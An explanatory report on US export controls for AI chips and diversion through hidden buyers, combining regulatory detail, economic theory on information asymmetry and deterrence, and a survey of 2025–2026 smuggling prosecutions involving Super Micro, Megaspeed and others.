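# Hidden buyers and AI chip export controls: physical barriers, chip identity, attestation and provenance

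## How AI chip export controls work and what they assume about the buyer

United States export controls on AI chips limit who may receive the most powerful processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. The first rules date from October 2022, and the main target is China. A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted country or customer needs a government licence, which the government normally refuses for the most advanced chips.

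Export controls work only if someone on the selling side knows who the customer really is, and often only the customer knows. US prosecutors have described chips reaching China through freight forwarders in third countries, front companies and false paperwork about the end user, meaning the party that actually uses the chips. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a place, user or use that the rules do not allow. It could happen because the barrier is too weak or because the people guarding it cannot tell whom they are dealing with, and these problems call for different remedies.

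### Why the United States controls chips, and how

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its stated concerns are mostly military. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that advanced chips could serve military intelligence and the development of weapons of mass destruction, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also lists cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation. Governments could in principle try to restrict data or algorithms instead, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that chips are easier to control because large training runs need visible, power-hungry buildings, states can deny access to the hardware, and computing power can be counted. Diversion makes it doubtful that states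 can deny access.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what purpose, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. An exporter can measure a chip's performance and read the country off a shipping label, but it relies largely on the customer to say who will use the chip and for what purpose.

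The regulations list controlled AI chips under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. They assess chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across precisions, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both.

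Whether a chip export needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, which holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exports to subsidiaries elsewhere also need a licence if the parent company is headquartered in one of those countries or Macau, a rule that dates from November 2023 and that BIS reaffirmed in May 2026. An exporter therefore cannot rule out a licence requirement just because the buyer's address is in a friendly country. BIS reviews licence applications either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless the applicant can show why it should approve.

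The rules have changed often. BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated them a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with caps by country, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. On 19 November 2026, a further rule formally scrapped the Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. It also extended the licensing system to data centres that sell Chinese companies large amounts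 of remote access, which means using chips over a network, usually for rent, without taking delivery of them.

The conditions attached to the January reopening show how much a licence can reveal. The chip must score below 21,000 TPP and move data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must certify that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. It must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The recipient must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the goods for.

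An exporter does not file such an application when selling the same chip to a country that needs no licence. The government therefore learns most about openly Chinese buyers and far less about sales in friendly countries, where a barred buyer would hide.

### One chip's journey

Nvidia, the American company whose processors are usually involved in these cases, designs its chips but does not make them. They are made outside the United States by a foundry, a factory that builds chips to other firms' designs. The foundry knows the chip in great detail. When a customer is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, the foundry is supposed to watch for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives it a way to estimate the transistor count, by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the area of the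 chip. The foundry has no particular reason to know anything about the eventual buyer of an Nvidia chip.

The chip then goes into a server built by a company such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder, so the seller at least deals with the firm that claims it will run the machines. Many others buy through intermediaries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, that rarely sell to end customers and instead supply smaller resellers scattered around the world.

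Suppliers lose some knowledge of the end user each time chips change hands. The distributor knows its reseller, and the reseller knows the name on the purchase order, the delivery address and what the customer chose to say about its plans. A data-centre operator can count the machines in its racks and see who pays the bill, but if it rents out computing power, it may not know whom the tenant is acting for. Only the end user knows the full arrangement, and an end user barred from buying the chips has good reason not to disclose it.

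BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on overseas customers, as Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. He points out that manufacturing abroad makes diversion harder for American officials to spot or interrupt. Licence applications and export filings show quantities and named end users, but Avellar and Grunewald note that these records add up past shipments and do not show the current stock at a site, so a server that has since been moved elsewhere is still counted.

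As of July 2026, BIS also had a relatively small budget and outdated technology, according to the same account, and the administration had asked Congress for $450 million for the following fiscal year. The agency cannot track every server, so it relies on the companies that sell them.

### What a seller is supposed to know

Many duties under the export regulations apply only to a person who has "knowledge" of the end use, the end user or the final destination. The regulatory definition, which the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement reproduces, covers "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists, as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

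That wording has been in the regulations since 1996, but BIS has only recently begun to use its full scope. In July 2025 BIS and the Justice Department announced a $140 million resolution with an American supplier of chip-design software over exports to China. In *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, Carlson (2025) writes that the BIS part of the resolution was based on what the company had "reason to know", and reads this as an escalation. The case concerned software, but the same definition applies to chips. Criminal cases are harder to bring because the Justice Department needs evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct.

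In practice, sellers apply the standard by watching for "red flags", BIS's term for odd circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. Examples in its guidance include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. When a red flag appears, the seller must inquire. If the answers do not explain it, the seller should either not go ahead with the deal or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

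When no red flag appears, the seller may generally take the customer's word. Under the guidance, exporters have no duty to "go behind" what a customer tells them unless the regulations expressly require it. The guidance limits this with the instruction "Do not self-blind". A company may not, for example, tell its sales staff to steer customers away from talking about the end use, and a policy of avoiding bad news would usually count against it in an enforcement case.

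The ban on self-blinding prohibits a seller from deliberately blocking information that comes to it in the normal course of business, but the seller need not look for more unless there is a red flag. A competent front company avoids raising one by having a website, a plausible business plan and an address that is not a freight forwarder's.

One entry on BIS's list treats uncertainty about the "ultimate owner or user" as a red flag in itself, particularly for advanced computing items. Read literally, this would cover many sales through distributors. In practice, a buyer can dispel the uncertainty by supplying a name, which may be false. The November 2026 rule also requires exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate whether persons in arms-embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers. But the new data-centre control still depends on the exporter's "knowledge"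 at the time of the transaction (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Resale weakens the arrangement further. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. The foreign reseller is still bound by American law, which "follows the goods", but that law is hard to enforce in the part of the chain that American officials can see least. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but an arrest usually requires extradition, and tracing the goods requires company records in a country whose government may not help.

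### Where, who and what for

Two terms help distinguish the ways export controls can fail. A *physical gap* is the separation a control puts between hardware and a barred user, whether by border, distance or refused shipment. *Information asymmetry* means that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. Here, the buyer knows who will use the chips, but the seller and the regulator do not.

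Chip controls began as an attempt to create a physical gap, and BIS still describes them that way. When it announced the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) spoke of bringing remote access into line with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of technology. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, points out that the controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up. Ansari argues more broadly that the controls assume users and uses can be checked after the sale, and diversion through third countries detected, but provide no means of doing either. This is slightly too harsh, because BIS inspects some customers abroad and the January 2026 licences require recipients to screen their remote users. However, both measures cover a small part of the trade, and the buyer does the screening.

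A regulator has to answer three questions about each chip to close the information gap, and Avellar and Grunewald sort their proposed checks by these questions.

- **Where is it?** Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where it is supposed to be. It only works if the regulator can tell one chip from another, which calls for a hardware identity: a secret key or measurable physical trait unique to that chip. Remote attestation builds on this, with a signed statement from the chip about which chip it is and what firmware it runs.
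- **Who benefits from it?** This means finding the end user and also the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the paperwork. KYC checks bear on this question. So does provenance, the record of a chip's origin and of each party that has held it since, which a government could keep in a central chip registry.
- **What is it used for?** The November 2026 rule gives this legal weight. A data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing, equal to about 570 chips at the January ceiling, but BIS exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. The same racks, rented to the same customer, may or may not need a licence depending on the software they run.

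The answers can differ, as an invented sale shows. Northlight Compute, a company registered in Lisbon, orders 125 servers with eight advanced chips in each. Portugal is not among the countries for which these chips need a licence. The reseller asks about ownership, and Northlight sends a company record that names its Portuguese director as sole owner. It also sends a lease on a data hall with enough power and cooling. The reseller sees no red flag. The servers arrive in Lisbon with the correct customs papers, technicians install them in the data hall, and all 1,000 chips stay there for the rest of their working lives.

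However, the director holds the shares under a private agreement on behalf of an AI company in Shenzhen, whose engineers log in to the machines and train their models on them. Because Northlight's true parent is headquartered in China, the sale needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused.

The servers are in Lisbon, so no border check failed. An inspector there would find every serial number in place, and a chip that could prove its location would correctly report Portugal. Either check could have exposed the scheme if Northlight had shipped the servers to Shenzhen instead. But the fact that makes this sale unlawful is in the director's private agreement, which neither the reseller nor BIS has.

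## Why not knowing the buyer weakens a barrier: the theory

Northlight's director knew something that the reseller and BIS did not, and that was enough to get 1,000 chips past the controls. Three economics papers written between 1968 and 1973 help explain how this happens and what might prevent it. None deals with export law, so applying them to chips takes some adjustment.

### Hidden information

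*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars as its main example. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good, but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for people with good cars, so some of them keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and the price falls with it.

In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, owners will sell only cars they value at less than *p*, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2 and a buyer will pay at most three-quarters of *p*. Buyers won't pay more than 2 either, because even if every car is on offer, the average one is worth only 1.5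 to them.

In a chip sale the buyer has the hidden information, so Akerlof's example of medical insurance is a closer match. Applicants know more about their own health than the insurer does. When the insurer raises its premium to cover the cost of unhealthy applicants, the healthiest drop out first and leave a sicker pool behind, which economists call adverse selection. The same could happen with chip buyers. Long licence queues and intrusive questionnaires drive off honest customers who can buy from another supplier or use a less powerful chip, while a front company has fewer alternatives and puts up with the trouble. If 950 honest firms and 50 fronts want chips, fronts are 5% of the customers. If the burden drives away 300 of the honest firms, that share rises to about 7%.

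Unlike a chip seller, an insurer loses money on sick customers, so it has its own reason to identify them. A chip seller earns as much from a front company as from any other buyer, and the harm falls on national security. Unless the law penalizes the seller for its mistakes, it has little commercial reason to check buyers carefully.

Akerlof describes several institutions that counteract hidden information, including guarantees, which put the risk on the party that knows more. The nearest equivalent in the chip trade is the customer's written promise about the end use. That promise shifts the risk to the customer only if somebody can penalize the customer for breaking it.

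### Proof that a front cannot cheaply copy

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how the better-informed party can show what it is. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they judge by traits they can observe. These are either "signals", such as education, which the applicant can change by spending money or effort, or "indices", such as nationality, which the applicant cannot change.

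A signal distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive workers get *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the more productive workers more without improving the sorting.

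Most of what a chip buyer shows a seller fails Spence's test. A company registration and a website cost a front about as much as they cost an honest firm. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. Investigators can take years to expose one and add it to the government's blacklist. Spence also found that a requirement can persist even when it gives the employer no information, because each applicant who ignores it loses out. Some customer paperwork may survive for this reason.

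A chip that regularly proves its location would be a better signal. A buyer who means to keep the machines in Lisbon can easily provide that proof, but it ruins the plan of a buyer who means to ship them to Shenzhen. It would not catch Northlight, whose chips stay in Lisbon. Spence makes the same point about jobs. A trait can be a useful signal for one kind of work but not another, because how hard it is to acquire may depend only on the ability that the first kind requires. Exposing Northlight would take some proof of independence that is easy for a firm with no hidden parent to provide and hard for a firm that has one.

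When buyers can easily offer credible proof, failing to offer it also becomes evidence about them. In a 2004 lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, the economist David Autor explains that bad products lower the price of good ones when nobody can credibly disclose quality, and that good products lower the price of bad ones when they can. If most honest buyers let their chips report a location, a buyer who refuses attracts suspicion.

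### What a good check leaves behind

To illustrate how much screening can achieve, suppose 1,000 companies want to buy chips and 50 of them are fronts. The seller's check catches 90% of the fronts and wrongly flags 5% of the honest buyers.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fronts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest buyers | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| All buyers | about 93 | about 907 | 1,000 |

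The check reduces the share of fronts from one in 20 among all buyers to about one in 180 among those who pass. But a flagged company is still slightly more likely to be legitimate than a front, so a seller who refuses every flagged company turns away about 48 legitimate customers, and a seller who investigates them all needs enough staff to do so.

The results also depend on how common fronts are. If only 5 of the 1,000 buyers were fronts, the same check would flag four or five of them along with about 50 honest firms, so more than nine in ten flags would be false. A check is therefore more useful where regulators already expect diversion.

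### What it takes to deter a smuggler

Screening tries to stop a bad sale, while deterrence tries to make it not worth attempting. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an ordinary economic choice: a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of spending the same time and money on something else. The expected utility is

EU = *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*)

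where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* the income from the offence, *f* the punishment expressed in money, and U the value the offender puts on each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average result, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*, so the offence pays whenever *Y* is greater than *pf*.

A hypothetical smuggler makes 20 if nobody notices the shipment and loses 100 if officials catch it. In Becker's terms, *Y* is 20 and *f* is 120, because a smuggler who is caught forgoes the 20 as well as losing the 100. Smuggling becomes unprofitable once the chance of being caught rises above 20/120, or about 17%. If *f* doubled to 240, that threshold would fall to just over 8%.

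For this smuggler, doubling the punishment deters as much as doubling its probability. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think probability matters more, and shows that in this model their view implies that offenders like risk. Probability also matters more in most of the estimates the paper cites for seven American felonies. Those felonies included burglary and car theft, though, and a company that trades in servers may be more cautious than the people who commit them.

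Becker's *p* is the chance of conviction, and detection is only the first step. If half of the smugglers whom officials detect go unpunished, the detection rate needed in the example doubles to about 33%. Raising *p* also costs money, and Becker weighs that cost and the cost of punishment against the harm that enforcement prevents. A government that does the same may reasonably stop short of catching everyone. Becker mentions that fingerprinting makes a given level of enforcement cheaper, and a chip with its own identity could help investigators in a similar way.

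### Why regulators restrict whole countries

A regulator who cannot tell buyers apart can still see which country each one is in. Spence observed that employers who cannot tell applicants apart treat each one as an average member of the group with the same visible characteristics, and export controls have grouped companies by country in much the same way. CNAS argues that the controls apply regardless of end user because neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has the chips after export. The October 2023 update extended the controls to dozens more countries that BIS suspected of passing chips on to China.

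The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took this furthest. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out its main limits. Buyers in 18 allied countries and partners faced no restrictions. Ordinary buyers in each other country, except the countries of concern, could together obtain the equivalent of up to 50,000 advanced processors, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 processors needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap.

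A cap limits the damage an unidentified front can do. If the five fronts that passed the check in the example had each bought 1,700 chips, they would have obtained 8,500 in total. But any number of companies in a country could use the 1,700-chip allowance, and a smuggler could always register another company.

Companies could also earn better treatment, as Spence's workers could. A "national verified end user" could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 processors over two years. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these purchases did not count against the country's allocation. To qualify, a company had to meet requirements on ownership, personnel and supply chains, and protect its chips and data to FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security. An established cloud company would find this far easier than a shell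 company would.

The burden on honest buyers helped end the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on industry and diplomatic damage from "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. As a result, nobody found out whether the caps would have reduced diversion.

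In November 2026, BIS went back to sorting by country and set licence requirements for five countries. This time, as Morrison Foerster explain, it excluded sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, provided the exporter reports the sales. Whether a sale to one of these countries needs a licence now depends partly on where the buyer's parent company is based. That helps honest American firms, but a local firm with no hidden owner still has to apply for a licence.

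### Letting chips earn easier treatment

Conditional export controls would set looser limits for chips with security features that make diversion easier to detect or less useful. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worked out a version for the Diffusion Rule in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. In less trusted countries, the computing power a company could buy each year without a licence would fall from the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips to 200. The company could still buy up to the equivalent of 1,700 if BIS had certified the chips as "High Security", for example because they had a feature for verifying that they had not moved to a prohibited country.

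The proposal would reward honest buyers for choosing chips that a smuggler would avoid, and manufacturers for making them. Burga accepts that a buyer could take a chip offline, but argues that BIS would notice its silence and know where to look. There is also a precedent in a 2016 BIS rule, which relaxed restrictions on transferring sensitive data if the sender encrypted it to a high standard.

BIS would have trouble writing requirements for features that do not exist yet, and it lacks the staff to test them. Owners might also tamper with the chips. Burga would make manufacturers prove that the features work, and would exclude China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the features. He also argues that the plan carries little risk because it only tightens the rules for ordinary chips, so a broken security feature would leave the controls no weaker than before. This argument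 depends on starting from a generous allowance. Where every sale already needs a licence, exempting secure chips would loosen the controls, and a broken feature would let chips through.

### When knowledge can replace a barrier

Better knowledge of buyers can replace part of a barrier that is broad only because the regulator cannot tell them apart. If officials could reliably identify the 50 fronts among 1,000 buyers, they could lift a cap on the other 950 without losing any protection. A broader barrier can also replace knowledge, since a total export ban would require no knowledge of foreign buyers, though it would end all honest trade.

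In Becker's formula, the expected penalty is the probability of punishment, *p*, multiplied by its severity, *f*. A government can therefore make up for a low probability with a heavy punishment, but if either is zero, the smuggler has nothing to fear. Screening is also weak when failing it carries little penalty. Suppose a rejected front loses only its registration fee and can try again under a new name. If the check catches 90% of fronts each time, a smuggler would need ten attempts on average. At a few thousand dollars each, that is a small price for access to 1,700 chips, which Burga valued at $42.5 million.

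An effective barrier also makes smuggling more profitable, because it makes chips scarce for the buyers it blocks and so raises their price. If the hypothetical smuggler's gain rises from 20 to 40 while the loss stays at 100, the chance of being caught has to exceed 40/140, or about 29%, to deter smuggling, instead of 17%. Tighter restrictions can therefore require better detection just to keep smuggling from increasing. Legal sales under the licences available since January 2026 should have the opposite effect, reducing what Chinese buyers will pay smugglers for chips up to about the H200's level, though not for better ones.

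It also matters when the hidden buyer is discovered. If the reseller had learned of the director's private agreement before shipping, it could have refused the order without involving a court. Once the servers are running in Lisbon, BIS needs a penalty that is effective against the people behind Northlight, who are in Shenzhen.

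## What prosecutions and company records show about hidden buyers

Real suspects can be as hard to reach as the people behind Northlight. In the largest prosecution over diverted AI servers, two of the three men now facing charges are fugitives. Court documents from that case and several others describe who ordered the servers, what the buyers told the sellers and where the machines went. Most of these documents are indictments, whose accusations prosecutors still have to prove, and only a few defendants have pleaded guilty.

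### Super Micro and "Company-1"

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call only "Company-1", to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its premises in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then allegedly repackaged them and sent them to the real customers in China.

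Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department's March account gives a diversion figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of those purchases, allegedly went to China.

The scheme allegedly got past several checks. Documents named Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the orders. As the orders grew, Super Micro's export compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

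In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled such sites with thousands of non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. They are accused of trying to fool the inspectors, but not of succeeding. If the allegations are right, counting the cases and reading their labels would not have exposed the replicas.

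If these allegations are true, a member of Super Micro's board knew where the servers were going, but its compliance team did not. More thorough know-your-customer questions would not have helped much, because the customer was preparing its answers with the compliance team's colleagues. The team needed evidence that neither Company-1 nor Liaw controlled, such as a signed message from the chips.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later argued that the men had deceived the company too, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate the export control laws. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

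### Megaspeed, a customer that failed a check

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced the March indictment with a new one that connects the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that faces no charges itself. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names an additional defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the new indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially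 linked Megaspeed to alleged chip smuggling.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Super Micro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025, and that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

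The check on Megaspeed therefore worked, but the order was then allegedly placed in a Japanese company's name. A rejected buyer does not need to register a new shell company if an established firm in a friendly country will order for it. To catch the second order, Super Micro would have had to find out whom the Japanese company was buying for, which is harder than recognising a name it had already blocked.

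Megaspeed's ownership is also hard to establish. Kondi (2026) investigated it in *Covert Compute* for C4ADS, a Washington research group that works from public records. Bloomberg and *The New York Times* had reported that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Kondi found a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" who may have ties to China.

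The headquarters rule covers Megaspeed if its ultimate parent is based in China, but not if it has a Singaporean parent whose owners merely do business there. The legality of many of Megaspeed's imports could therefore depend on a question about its ownership that a specialist with corporate records could not answer definitively.

It is also unclear where all of Megaspeed's chips are. According to the research group Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Chips in storage or at other sites could account for some of the gap. Reuters found Chinese loan records listing up to $270 million of AI servers and modules at firms linked to the family and associates of Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026)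 points out that the records do not show whether the servers contained barred chips or how they entered China.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business", that it has procedures for complying with export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has also said it is carrying out an internal inquiry.

The government took a long time to act against Megaspeed. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department confirmed in a joint statement in November that they were investigating the company. The investigation began in 2024, and American and Singaporean officials made an on-site check in June 2025, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after that check, according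 to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed now needs a licence for every item covered by the export regulations, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS did not have to establish that diversion had happened. Its stated reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List Over Risk* (2026), was a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion.

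### What Nvidia says it knew

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had stopped supplying Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). Nvidia could act on the refusal without knowing who owned Megaspeed. An honest customer can easily open a box, so a refusal is grounds for suspicion, as Autor's argument about disclosure predicts.

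Jensen Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, have given different dates for when Nvidia cut off Megaspeed. Huang said it was June 2025 (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). The day before, Teter had told two House committees that it was October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block*, 2026). Bloomberg has found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 cut-off (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). How many of those imports Nvidia could have prevented may depend on which date is right. Chips already with distributors or server builders could also have reached Megaspeed without any further sale by Nvidia.

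Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Megaspeed's head, Alice Huang, who is no relation. He therefore knew her far better than most chief executives know their buyers, yet he testified that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. The December indictment accuses neither of them of wrongdoing. He promised to "get to the bottom" of it, and Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the company has delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export violations.

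Nvidia's earlier accounts show that an invoice can reveal little about a chip's location. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore made up 18% of its revenue, or $23.7 billion, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, takes these figures as a sign that the company's business never depended on knowing where its chips went. The figures are not in themselves evidence of smuggling, because multinational customers often centralise invoicing and Nvidia disclosed that the goods almost always went elsewhere. But a regulator who relied on billing locations to trace the chips would have looked in the wrong country for most of that $23.7 billion in sales.

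### Exporters who knew, and one order that failed

In several other cases, prosecutors have charged the exporters themselves. The best-established case is in Texas, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*, the case involved exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips over about eight months, so the value of the chips that got through may be lower.

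Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese citizens, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, in August 2025. Geng and Yang allegedly used a Californian company to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips to China without authorisation. The alleged exports ran from October 2022, when the controls began, to July 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

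In November 2025 the Department of Justice announced a case in Florida against two Americans and two Chinese nationals over conduct that allegedly began in September 2023. Prosecutors say the defendants lied about where Nvidia GPUs were going. They also received more than $3.8 million in transfers from China, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. If the allegations are right, the payments pointed to the real customers despite the false account of the destination. An October 2026 indictment concerning a company called Earthmade Computer involves more than $300 million.

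Know-your-customer rules depend on an exporter who wants to know who the customer is, or at least fears being caught not knowing. An exporter who is part of the scheme already knows and is hiding it, so BIS, or the company that supplied the exporter, has to get the information by a route the exporter does not control.

Another prosecution, from March 2026, involves an order that suppliers may have stopped. The Department of Justice alleges that three people named Zheng, Kelly and English used the names of Thai companies to buy servers they meant to send to China. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the would-be smugglers had "failed to clear our diligence process" and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling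 Case*).

Nvidia has an interest in saying that its checks work, but other evidence suggests they sometimes do. Teter testified that Nvidia had blocked several deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would buy the servers, and Super Micro's own compliance team stopped Megaspeed. Orders that a supplier refuses rarely end up in court, so prosecutions probably understate how often checks on buyers succeed. They also leave out smugglers who haven't been caught.

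### Buyers who named themselves

Some end users are easier to find in Chinese records than in American ones. Kondi combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data, and identified three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China: opaque ownership, which Megaspeed illustrates, direct purchases by universities and research institutions, and shipments through third countries.

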